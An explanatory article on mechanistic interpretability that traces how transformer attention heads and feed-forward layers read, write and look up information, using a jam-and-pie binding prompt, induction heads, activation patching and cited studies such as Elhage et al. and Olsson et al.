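# How attention heads and feed-forward layers in transformers read, write and look up information

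## What memory, variables and binding mean in a transformer

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of text fragments. In most current language models, it predicts the next fragment. It consists of matrices of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts and which stay fixed while the model processes text. It has no built-in variables, storage cells or lookup instruction, yet trained transformers keep track of who did what in a story, follow assignments through a short program and return facts that the prompt doesn't contain.

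Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out which internal computations produce such behaviour, have traced parts of it to two kinds of component. Attention heads copy information from one place in the text to another. Feed-forward layers add stored vectors when their input matches a stored pattern. Researchers describe both in computing terms (memory, reading, writing, pointers), which are accurate in some places and misleading in others. The easiest way to see where is to follow one prompt through the network.

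### One prompt from start to finish

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, study how language models answer questions like "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" A decoder-only transformer, the left-to-right type behind most chat assistants, first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. If each word and punctuation mark is one token, this prompt has twelve. Each token has a row in a large table called the embedding matrix. The model fetches that row, which is a vector of several hundred numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one.

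A transformer also needs information about word order. Older models add a position vector to each embedding. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that most current models instead build position into the matching step of attention. In those models, the two occurrences of "pie" start as identical vectors.

The twelve vectors then pass through a stack of blocks (often called layers in papers), each with two parts. In the first part, several attention heads work in parallel. For each position, a head computes match scores for that position and every earlier one, then copies in a mix of their information, weighted by the scores. In the second part, a feed-forward layer, also called the MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions, and only forward in the text. After a few blocks, the vector at the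 first "pie" can therefore contain information about "Ann", but not the reverse, because "pie" comes later.

After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the last position, the question mark, to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities. If the model has worked correctly, "Ann" scores highest. Any information that favours "Ann" over "Pete" must therefore already be in that one vector.

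### Why writing means adding

The running vector at each position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the two updates in block $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out a rescaling step (layer normalisation). Neither update replaces the vector. Each part computes an output and adds it to what was there, so the stream at any depth is the original embedding plus the sum of all the outputs so far.

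The terms "reading" and "writing" come largely from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A component reads by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, which picks up some directions and ignores others. It writes by adding its result back to the stream. Addition can work as storage because later components can still read the parts separately. Suppose the stream has two dimensions, and one component writes (3, 0) while another writes (0, 5). The sum is (3, 5), and a later component that reads only the first coordinate still recovers the 3. Real models do this with subspaces, which are sets of directions that needn't line up with the coordinates. A single attention head typically handles only 64 or 128 dimensions of the stream.

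What a component writes stays until another component removes it by reading it and adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such removal. Some feed-forward neurons had input and output weights pointing in nearly opposite directions, and some heads attended mainly to their own position and appeared to subtract what they read there.

The residual stream also has too few dimensions for each component to have its own. By one estimate, the feed-forward neurons in the first 25 blocks of a 50-block model outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one. The usual hypothesis is that many features share overlapping directions (superposition), in which case a component reading from the stream also picks up a little of what others wrote.

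### Contextual and parametric memory

The model has the information that Pete loves jam only because the prompt contains it. No weights change when the model processes the sentence, and the information lasts only as long as the activations, the vectors computed for this text. The model learned in training that jam is a food and that "who" asks for a person. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the standard terms contextual memory, for activations and caches formed during processing, and parametric memory, for what training or later editing has put into the weights, especially those of the feed-forward layers. *Learning to Remember* (2026) also uses "parametric memory" for activation caches, which most other authors would call contextual.

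People mainly associate attention with contextual memory and feed-forward layers with parametric memory. Barez and colleagues write that attention "primarily" routes and combines information across positions, while feed-forward layers "often" transform features and retrieve facts. The qualifiers are needed because the rules by which a head matches and copies are also weights. In small models with no feed-forward layers, Elhage and colleagues found learned associations such as "Israel", later "K", then "nes" (as in "Knesset"), which shows that attention weights can hold facts about the world. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) studied one-layer models that had memorised sequences. Their heads specialised in particular positions and supplied the feed-forward layer with the context it needed at each step, so recall from the weights depended on both components.

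### The comparison with a computer

*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) describes the classical account, in which a computer has addressable read/write memory. A variable serves as an address, and the location at that address contains the variable's current value. This mechanism doesn't depend on which value is stored, so one program can run on any input.

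| | Computer memory | Contextual memory, read by attention | Parametric memory in feed-forward weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | A number that picks out one cell | No fixed number; a query matches earlier positions by content or place | No fixed number; the input matches stored patterns |
| Stored content | Exact bits | Vectors with several kinds of information overlaid | Vectors fixed by training |
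| Read | Exact copy of one cell | Weighted mix over positions | Weighted sum of stored vectors |
| Write | To any cell | Addition to the stream at the current position | Only by training or editing |
| Overwrite | Old content is gone | Old content must be cancelled by its negative | Weights must change, perhaps with side effects |

The mechanism in the middle column works most like a computer when a head puts nearly all its weight on a single position, because the mix then effectively copies one record. Attention also keeps the records separate. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with recurrent designs, which repeatedly compress the whole past into one or a few states.

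The analogy fails worst for overwriting. Information only flows forward, so a later token can add a new record but can't alter what an earlier position holds. If the story went on "Now Ann loves ale", the record at the first "pie" would stay unchanged, and the model would have to favour the newer record when answering. A block can cancel what an earlier block wrote by adding its negative, but only within the same position.

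### Variables, bindings and pointers

Take a program of three lines:

```
k = 2
j = k
print(j)
```

Here *k* and *j* are variables, names that can stand for different things at different times, and 2 is a value. The first line creates a binding, a link between a variable and a value. Later steps can use the binding, and a later line could change it. The second line contains no number, so Python looks up *k*, finds 2 and binds *j* to 2. Setting *k* to 5 afterward would not change *j*. A system that has only the text could also store the note "*j* is the same as *k*" and look up the value later. Such a note is a pointer, a stored item that indicates where to find another item. Dereferencing means following a variable or a pointer to what it stands for. If the system stored the note, the third line takes two steps, from *j* to *k* and from *k* to 2.

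The jam-and-pie prompt has no *j* or *k*, but it poses the same problem. "Pete loves pie, Ann loves jam" contains the same words as the prompt, so a model that only registered which words occurred couldn't choose between Ann and Pete. It has to bind Pete to jam and Ann to pie, then use "pie" in the question to find the name bound to it. If the vector at the question mark at some stage contains something like "the name in the second clause", that content is a pointer, and the attention step that uses it to fetch "Ann" is dereferencing. These terms describe what the vector does in the computation. Whether a model that does this is manipulating symbols is a separate and much older dispute.

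"Key" and "value" have different meanings in attention and in feed-forward layers. In attention, they are vectors that the model computes for every token. The head matches a query against the key and copies the value. In feed-forward layers, they are fixed weights. Zhang and colleagues define a neuron as a pair of a key weight, which detects a pattern in the input, and a value weight, which the layer adds to the residual stream in proportion to the match. The two components are still alike, and *Locas* (2026) treats both as soft look-up tables, one built from the context and the other fixed in the parameters. Neither kind of value is the same as the value of a variable, such as 2 when *k* = 2. A head's attention value at some position might carry a variable's value, its name, or neither.

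### Three ways of testing what a model does

Researchers can't tell that Ann is bound to pie just by looking at a list of several thousand numbers, so their evidence comes mostly from three methods, which support claims of different strength.

Probing tests whether information is present in a vector. A researcher runs many prompts of the same form with different names and foods, collects the vector at, say, the first "pie", and trains a small classifier, usually a linear one, to predict who loves that food. High accuracy on new prompts means that the information can be decoded from that vector. Some of that accuracy may come from what the classifier itself learned in training, so researchers often train it on random labels as well and measure how much its accuracy drops.

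Even a probe that passes the check doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this on a probe that tells true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model from Google. They split the model's activations into thousands of features and ranked the features twice, by alignment with the probe and by how strongly the model's own True/False answer responded to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Removing shared features flipped the answer on 13 to 27 per cent of statements, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent. These percentages come from one probe in one model and won't carry over to others, but the warning probably applies more widely.

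Ablation asks whether the model needs a component. The researcher sets its output to zero, or to its average over many texts, and watches what happens to "Ann". One can also ablate a single direction $w$, for instance one that a probe has found, and leave the rest of the vector $h$ in place:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

A model may still give the right answer after a component is disabled, even if that component normally contributes to it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes backup heads, which take over when another head fails, and cites a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70 per cent of the lost contribution. If the model no longer answers "Ann", the disabled component may have a more general role, such as helping the model parse English at all.

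An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, tests what a piece of the model's state does. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies some activations from the first run into the second, and lets the second run continue. Here is one for the running example.

- Original: "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?"
- Counterfactual: "Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam. Who loves pie?"

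The correct answer to both prompts is Ann. Suppose we copy the residual stream at the final question mark from the counterfactual run into the original run, after some block in the middle of the stack, and leave the earlier positions unchanged. If the copied vector contains "the name in the first clause", which was the right pointer in the counterfactual, the remaining blocks use it to look up the name in the original text. The first clause there is about Pete, so the model answers "Pete". Neither prompt produces that answer by itself, so it is good evidence that the vector carried a position.

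The patch can reveal the pointer only at intermediate depths. Near the bottom, both vectors represent little more than a question mark, and near the top, the vector already contains the finished choice, "Ann", so the patch changes nothing in either case. Researchers therefore repeat the swap block by block. In a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the information used for retrieval builds up at the last position in layers 16 to 18. They also report that earlier experiments with two or three pairs fit the positional account, so "Pete" is the expected result here, though results for longer lists are less clear-cut.

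If the answer had stayed "Ann" at every depth, the test would have been much less informative. The vector might have contained the word "pie", which the model would then look up in the original text, or a direct pointer to "Ann". This pair of prompts can't be used to tell the two apart, because an intervention only reveals what differs between its two inputs.

The direction of copying also matters. Changing Ann to Bob in the original prompt makes Bob the correct answer. Copying activations from the Ann run into the Bob run tests whether they are *sufficient* to bring "Ann" back, while copying from the Bob run into the Ann run tests whether the activations being replaced are *necessary* to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can disagree. If the answer depends on two heads jointly, restoring only one doesn't bring the answer back, but corrupting either one breaks it. If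 one head is a full backup for the other, restoring either one is enough, and corrupting only one does no visible damage.

For this reason, a convincing case usually combines several interventions and tests them on prompts that weren't used to find the mechanism. Even then, the account is rarely complete. Barez and colleagues estimate that the components researchers identify for a behaviour together typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of its variance.

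## How attention heads read, write and work in sequence

To bring "Ann" to the end of the jam-and-pie prompt, an attention head has to put most of its attention weight on the position that holds the name. It also has to copy the name, rather than something else stored there, into a form that later layers can use. Elhage and colleagues showed that a head's parameters split into one part that determines where it attends and another that determines what it copies.

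### Where to read and what to copy

Let $x_j$ be the residual stream at position $j$. A head working at position $i$ multiplies $x_i$ by a query matrix $W_Q$. It multiplies the stream at position $i$ and at every earlier position by a key matrix $W_K$. The dot product of the query with a key is the match score $s_{ij}$, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

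$$s_{ij}=(W_Qx_i)^\top(W_Kx_j),\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\le i}e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

Real models also divide the scores by a constant, which one can treat as part of the weights. A head "attends to" a position when it gives that position a large weight. The head then computes a value for each position with a matrix $W_V$, mixes the values by weight and multiplies the mix by an output matrix $W_O$. The result is what the head adds to the stream at position $i$:

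$$h_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,W_OW_V\,x_j.$$

The four matrices act only in pairs. The attention score depends on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through the product $W_Q^\top W_K$, the query-key circuit, which determines where the head reads. The product $W_OW_V$, the output-value circuit, determines what the head copies and into which subspace. $W_V$ selects the directions to read at the source, and $W_O$ sets the directions to write at the destination. These can differ, so a head can copy one token's identity to another position, in a subspace that represents "the previous word", where it doesn't interfere with the identity of the token already there.

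Each circuit can use only a small part of the stream. In GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019 that researchers still use as a standard test case, the stream has 768 dimensions and each head has 64. Both products are 768-by-768 matrices, but each can use at most 64 independent directions in the stream.

Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify studying the two halves of an attention head separately. If we run a model that has only attention layers, record every attention weight, and run it again with those weights frozen, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens, leaving aside layer normalisation. All of the model's nonlinearity therefore comes from the attention weights, which determine where its heads read.

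The split can cause errors in models with a single layer. Suppose a head attends from both "in" and "at" back to an earlier "keep", and copying from "keep" raises the logits of "mind" and "bay". The head then helps predict "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". But what it copies from "keep" doesn't depend on which word it attends from, so it also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the weights of their one-layer models.

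### Every read is a weighted mix

The softmax gives every position some weight, so a head never retrieves one record exactly. The weight on the right position depends on the number of other positions as well as on the scores. Suppose the right position scores 4 and one other position scores 0. Since $e^4\approx 54.6$ and $e^0=1$, the right position gets a weight of 54.6/55.6, or about 0.98. With fifty other positions at 0, its weight falls to 54.6/104.6, or about 0.52, and with a thousand it falls to about 0.05. Its score would have to rise to about 7.9 to bring the weight back to 0.98 with fifty other positions.

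A weight of 0.52 may still be good enough. Each of the fifty rivals gets slightly less than 0.01. If all the values have the same length and the rivals' values point in unrelated directions, the rivals mostly cancel, and their sum is about an eighth as long as the right record's contribution. If the rivals resemble each other, as fifty other names might, the part their values share gets a combined weight of 0.48, nearly as much as the right record's 0.52. A long list of similar items is therefore harder to read from than a long stretch of unrelated text.

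A head's attention weights add up to one, so it can't read nothing. In the models Elhage and colleagues studied, some heads attended to the first token of the text whenever they had no match. The value vector there is short, so reading it adds little. Researchers therefore often multiply each attention weight by the length of its value vector before interpreting the weight.

### Erasing by writing the opposite

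Elhage and colleagues found only hints that some components erase earlier content by writing its negative. A four-layer model called gelu-4l contains a clearer example of this.

One head in the model's first layer writes an output that seems to carry positional information, though its exact function is unclear. Projecting the residual stream onto the output's direction shows how much of the output is present at each stage, where 1 means all of it and 0 means none. Across 300 samples of training text, the median rises to about 1 when the head writes, stays there through the second layer, and drops close to 0 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of those heads write in the opposite direction, and their contributions typically add up to −0.9.

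The six heads cancel the first head's output because they read it. Subtracting that output from the input to the third layer's values, and changing nothing else, removes most of the cancellation.

This can mislead direct logit attribution, a common shortcut for interpreting models that multiplies one component's output by the model's final matrix to see which next tokens it makes more likely. After "I went to university at Michigan", the method suggests that the first-layer head makes "State" considerably more likely. But the measured effect is the same when that head is given unrelated text, so it can't come from the word "Michigan", and the third layer removes most of it before the end of the model. The example comes from one small model, and nobody has shown that later layers in that model reuse the freed directions, which one would expect from the comparison with memory management.

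### Channels between heads

Attention heads can read what heads in earlier layers wrote to the residual stream, which Elhage and colleagues call composition. In query composition, an earlier head's output feeds the query of a later head and changes what that head searches for. In key composition, it feeds the keys and changes what an earlier position matches. In value composition, it feeds the values and changes what the later head copies.

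Unlike query and key composition, value composition doesn't affect the attention pattern. If one head copies from position *a* to *b* and a later head copies from *b* to *c*, the pair acts like a single head that copies from *a* to *c*, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. For example, one head that attends to the subject of a clause and another that attends to the previous clause could together fetch the subject of the previous clause. In their small two-layer model, removing all virtual heads made little difference to the predictions. They expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models, where the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of layers.

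One can look for composition in the weights, without running the model. If $W_1$ is the output-value matrix of the earlier head and $W_2$ is a matrix through which the later head reads, the composition score is

$$\mathrm{CS}=\frac{\lVert W_2W_1\rVert_F}{\lVert W_2\rVert_F\,\lVert W_1\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high when the later head reads the directions that the earlier head writes. It works in toy models. In GPT-2 small, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found it too noisy to use: pairs of heads with a known connection didn't reliably score above random pairs.

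Splitting each head's matrix into 64 components, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction, gave a clean signal. The test case was a known circuit that completes sentences like "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". A duplicate-token head detects that "John" has occurred twice. Inhibition heads read the duplicate-token head's output through value composition, then make a mover head attend less to "John" through query composition. The mover head then copies "Mary".

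One component of an inhibition head composed with the mover head five standard deviations more strongly than the average of the others. The duplicate-token head used two components. These channels therefore take up only one or two of the stream's 768 dimensions. Merullo and colleagues tested a channel by deleting an inhibition head's strongest component and measuring how much more the mover head attended to "Mary" than to the first "John". For most inhibition heads, this difference fell by 7 to 14 per cent, which is a lot for one direction out of 64 but also shows that no single channel accounts for the whole difference.

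The channel carries a position in a list. Setting a component to larger or smaller values moved the mover head's attention between the first name and the second, regardless of which one was "John". The signal therefore encodes whether to skip the first or second name, but not the name itself. This is close to a pointer, as described in the previous section. Swapping the signal between matched prompts removed 97.5 per cent of the gap between the two names' logits, but it changed the model's answer in only 35 per cent of cases. The channel clearly has a major influence on the choice, but something else usually determines it.

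Narrow channels also have limited capacity. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small a shopping list, repeated all but one of the items in a different order, and had the model name the missing one. Three inhibition components together span a three-dimensional space, and different regions of it direct the mover head to different places in the list. With nine or ten items, the regions became small and began to fragment. When they set the components by hand to the region for the correct answer, accuracy on three items rose from 64 to 86 per cent. On eight items it reached about 51 per cent, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy on four. Choosing the region required knowing the answer, so the gain shows that the channel can hold more than the model normally puts into it. Models of up to 6.9 billion parameters also got worse as the list grew, but more slowly, and it is not known whether they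 use the same mechanism.

The method requires a fixed product of the query and key matrices, which most current models lack because they build position into the matching step. However, Merullo and colleagues found a similar one-dimensional inhibition channel in Pythia-160m, a small model from the non-profit EleutherAI.

They examined one case of key composition, in which a head that marks each token with its predecessor feeds an induction head, and found no such narrow channel. A plausible reason is that this link has to carry the identity of any token in the vocabulary, whereas an inhibition signal only has to identify a position in a short list.

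### An induction head at work

An induction head completes repeated sequences. Given a text of the form "A B … A", it predicts B, and it does so with the help of an earlier head:

1. At B, a previous-token head in an early layer attends one position back. It copies the identity of A into a separate subspace, so the stream at B now contains both "this token is B" and "the token before was A".
2. At the second A, the induction head forms a query from "this token is A".
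3. Its keys come from the "token before" subspace, so the query matches the key at B.
4. The output-value circuit copies "this token is B" to the second A and raises the logit of B.

The induction head uses key composition. It finds B by the token before it, and the key at B contains that information only because a head in an earlier layer put it there. A single attention layer can't do this, because its keys depend only on each token and its position.

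Elhage and colleagues fed their two-layer model a sequence of random tokens and then repeated it. During the repeat, the induction heads attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time. This is the clearest evidence that the heads follow a rule and don't just recall familiar phrases, because statistics about which words usually follow each other couldn't have helped with random tokens.

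Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, explain how weight matrices can store such a rule. They treat each matrix as an associative memory, a sum of stored pairs:

$$W=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\,v_ju_i^\top.$$

Here $u_i$ is an input vector, $v_j$ an output vector and $\alpha_{ij}$ the strength of the link between them. If the input vectors are nearly perpendicular, multiplying $W$ by $u_1$ returns the output linked to $u_1$ and very little of anything else. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space meet this condition fairly well, because two random vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions typically have a dot product of around $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.09 for 128 dimensions. Each additional pair adds a little interference.

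In a simplified transformer with two layers and one head per layer, three such memories are enough for an induction head:

$$W_K^1=\sum_t p_t\,p_{t-1}^\top,\qquad W_K^2=\sum_k e_k\,(Me_k)^\top,\qquad W_O^2=\sum_k u_k\,(Ve_k)^\top.$$

The first links each position vector $p_t$ to the one before it, which gives a previous-token head. The second links the embedding $e_k$ of each token to $Me_k$, the form in which the previous-token head writes that token one position later. The third links $Ve_k$, the form in which the induction head copies the token, to $u_k$, the direction that raises the token's logit.

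To test whether training produces this solution, Bietti and colleagues generated sequences of characters with the letter statistics of Shakespeare. Within a sequence, each of a few trigger characters was always followed by the same character, but that character differed between sequences. After a trigger's first appearance, an ordinary two-layer transformer predicted the next character with over 99 per cent accuracy when the triggers were the same throughout training, and with 95 per cent when they varied. A one-layer model reached about 55 per cent. In the simplified version, the trained matrices came close to the three memories above. The model had to form the output memory first, while its attention was still spread over the whole text, before it could learn where to attend.

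The head trained on varying triggers responded to any repeated character, while the head trained on fixed triggers responded only to those triggers, because its second memory had entries only for them. An induction head can therefore seem to follow a general rule when it is looking up entries in a table, and how broadly it generalizes depends on how much of the vocabulary the table covers.

*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (Wang and Sato, 2025) analyses the same kind of model mathematically. If the model uses a separate vector for each absolute position, the link that the previous-token head learns between a position and its predecessor gets weaker further into the text, roughly in proportion to $1/t$. Triggers usually first appear early, so training does little to strengthen the later links. Encoding the distance between two tokens instead keeps the link equally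 strong everywhere, but ties it to tokens seen in training, so the previous-token head stops working on unfamiliar ones.

The softmax adds to the problem. In one of Wang and Sato's constructions, the previous token scores 1 and every other token scores 0. The previous-token head then gives the right position an attention weight of 0.23 at the tenth token and 0.03 at the hundredth. Larger model weights would sharpen the match. Without them, each position holds a faint record of all the tokens before it and a stronger record of the one immediately before.

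### How much induction heads explain

In-context learning is the ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt without any change to the weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads account for most of this ability in models of every size. They defined an induction head as one that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token and raises that token's logit. They studied 34 transformers throughout training and ablated heads more than 50,000 times.

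Induction heads formed during a short phase early in training, visible as a bump in the training curve, and in-context learning improved sharply at the same time. Architectural changes that made the heads form earlier or later shifted the improvement in the same direction. In small models, ablating the heads at test time removed much of the in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but as medium and correlational for large models.

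They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Most people use the term to mean learning a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested this ability directly in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task, such as "give the opposite". Each prompt contained ten examples and a new item, and they ablated 1 to 20 per cent of the heads.

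Ablating function-vector heads hurt performance more than ablating induction heads, and the difference grew with model size. Ablating induction heads also initially seemed to hurt performance, but the two groups of heads are similar. Few heads ranked in the top 2 per cent on both measures, yet function-vector heads typically scored higher on induction than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test without ablating any induction heads that were also strong function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating the remaining induction heads hurt performance about as little as ablating random heads.

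These results are compatible with the 2022 measurements. When Yin and Steinhardt switched to the older measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew. But the results count against treating better prediction late in a text as evidence of learning a task from examples. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, both kinds of head mattered about equally for learning from examples too, so small models were a poor guide to larger ones here.

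Induction heads may help function-vector heads develop. In Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads that ended up as function-vector heads first behaved like induction heads and then lost that behaviour. Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the opposite direction. They suggest that learning the simpler induction mechanism helps models learn the function-vector mechanism, but they didn't test this by blocking induction heads during training.

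Token-by-token copying also can't explain how models repeat meaning. Translating a list of words resembles copying, but the tokens are different and there are often more or fewer of them. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second set of heads for this, which they call concept induction heads, in four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters.

To find concept induction heads, the researchers used words of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt contained random tokens followed by the word, and then the same random tokens again. The researchers took one head's output from the position just before the word was due to reappear and patched it into a run whose first half was different. They then checked whether this made "ax" more likely after "w". A head that copies only the next token would make "w"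 more likely but not "ax". Some heads did raise the probability of "ax", which suggests that they carry the whole word. The largest such effect was at least three times smaller for sequences of unrelated tokens. Concept induction heads also tend to attend to the last token of a word, where models gather information about the whole word, while token induction heads attend to the token they are about to copy.

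Ablation showed that the two routes are separable. With its token induction heads removed, Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta, could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate words and produce synonyms and antonyms. Removing concept induction heads impaired those three tasks but not nonsense copying. The model could copy ordinary English words in both cases. With 32 token induction heads disabled, models that were supposed to copy a text began to paraphrase it, and Llama-3-8b turned a Python loop into an equivalent one-line expression. The pattern was similar in three of the four models and less clear in the fourth, Pythia-6.9b. It was also weaker for single-token words, where token heads may also help with meaning.

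The concept heads seem to carry information that is largely independent of language. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 of these heads from a Spanish-to-Italian translation prompt and patched them into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt for a different word. The model tended to produce the Chinese translation of the first prompt's word.

### Why copying by match falls short of variable binding

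An induction head partly resembles variable binding because it links two items and uses the link later. The difference appears when the first section's prompt is extended to "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Ann loves". The current token, "loves", has occurred twice before, once followed by "jam" and once by "pie". A head that matches only the current token gives both the same score, so it cannot distinguish between them.

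A longer match solves this case. Elhage and colleagues mention two-layer models in which an additional head looks back more than one token, so that an induction head can match on more than the last word. If matches on "loves" and "Ann" each add 4 to the score, "pie" scores 8 and "jam" scores 4. A softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so between these two "pie" gets a weight of 0.98.

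But this works only because the cue repeats the original wording in the original order. For the question "Who loves pie?", the answer comes before "pie" in the original text, so an induction head would instead copy the full stop that followed it. An induction head fails in a similar way on the three-line program from the first section. At *j* in the last line, it finds the earlier *j* and copies the equals sign after it. Concept induction heads copy the meaning of a word rather than a token, but in these copying tests they still retrieve whatever came next. A binding needs to link Ann to pie as lover and loved, or *j* to its value, however the text arranges them. A later section explains how models do this for names and objects.

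Reassignment is also difficult. If a variable A is followed first by one token and later by another, its value should be the later token. Wang and Sato calculated what their associative-memory model would predict when neither pair had occurred in training. The earlier successor is recorded more sharply because fewer tokens come before it. The later one has a small advantage because the unfocused previous-token head also picks up a trace of the first A. If the first successor is at position 10, the model favours the second only if it comes by position 14, and after that it favours the outdated value. The basic mechanism therefore does not always favour the latest value, though a trained language model has many other heads that could correct this.

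The last limitation is in how heads handle combinations of inputs. The softmax can reward two matches at once when a head selects a position, as with "Ann" and "loves", but what the head copies still passes through a linear map. Bietti and colleagues point out that a linear memory turns the sum of two inputs into the sum of their two outputs, so it can't return a new vector that belongs only to the pair. Producing such a vector takes a nonlinear step, such as the one in a feed-forward layer.

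## How feed-forward layers act as key-value memories

A feed-forward layer multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. An attention head has no such nonlinear step when it copies information. Writing out the feed-forward calculation one neuron at a time shows why researchers call it a lookup.

### The layer as a sum of stored vectors

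Let $x$ be the residual stream at one position, written as a row of $d$ numbers. The layer has two weight matrices, $K$ and $V$, each with $d_m$ rows of length $d$. It computes

$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=f(xK^\top)\,V.$$

The product $xK^\top$ is a list of $d_m$ numbers, the dot products of $x$ with the rows $k_i$ of $K$. The function $f$ acts on each number separately. In the simplest case it is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying the resulting list by $V$ adds up the rows $v_i$ of $V$, each weighted by its number:

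$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{d_m} m_i\,v_i,\qquad m_i=f(x\cdot k_i).$$

Each pair of a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ is one memory cell, or neuron, and $m_i$ is its coefficient. Here is a layer with three cells and the input (2, 1):

| Key | Match with (2, 1) | Coefficient after ReLU | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | (0, 3) | (0, 6) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
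| (−1, 0) | −2 | 0 | (5, 5) | (0, 0) |

The output is (1, 7), and adding it to the stream gives (3, 8). The cell with the key (−1, 0) contributes nothing, however large its value is.

A cell can also respond to a combination of inputs. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 when the current word is "bank" and the second is 1 when the text is about rivers. If a cell has the key (1, 1) and subtracts 1 before the ReLU, its coefficient is 1 when both inputs are present and 0 when only one is. Its value can then make words that suit a river bank, rather than another kind of bank, more likely.

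### Differences from attention

A longer text gives an attention head more records to read from, but a feed-forward layer has the same cells for every text. A cell can respond to "Ann" while the model processes "pie" only if an attention head has already copied something about Ann to the position of "pie".

The coefficients don't have to sum to one either. If every match is negative, a ReLU layer without added constants writes nothing, which an attention head can't do. If many cells match, their contributions add together. With a softmax in place of the ReLU, the three cells above would get weights of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, and the output would shrink to (0.33, 2.50).

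A feed-forward layer becomes attention over fixed key-value pairs if a softmax replaces its activation function and its added constants are dropped. Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019) used this in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* to build a transformer with no feed-forward layers. They gave each attention head up to 2,048 extra key-value pairs, which are learned in training and stay the same for every text. The head applies a single softmax to these pairs and the ones from the context. The model was competitive with ordinary transformers, so attention over fixed pairs can replace a feed-forward layer. The experiment doesn't show what an ordinary feed-forward layer stores.

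The number of cells, $d_m$, is typically four times $d$, so the two matrices together have $8d^2$ entries, while the attention matrices in the same block have $4d^2$. Feed-forward layers therefore make up about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters.

### Gated layers

Most current models use a version with a third matrix. Shazeer (2020) introduced several such versions in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, and the one called SwiGLU became standard. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it. Each cell now has two vectors that read the input, $k_i$ and $g_i$, and its coefficient is a product:

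$$m_i=\mathrm{Swish}(x\cdot g_i)\,(x\cdot k_i),\qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Swish is a smooth relative of the ReLU, close to zero for very negative inputs and close to $z$ for large positive ones. The output is still a weighted sum of values, but the weights can now be negative. Suppose the cell with the key (−1, 0) has the gate vector (0, 1). For the input (2, 1), the gate is Swish(1) ≈ 0.73 and the match is −2, so the coefficient is −1.46. Under the ReLU this cell contributed nothing, but now it subtracts 1.46 times its value from the stream. Because one gated cell can add a vector for some inputs and subtract it for others, understanding what the cell does requires looking at both its most negative and its most positive coefficients.

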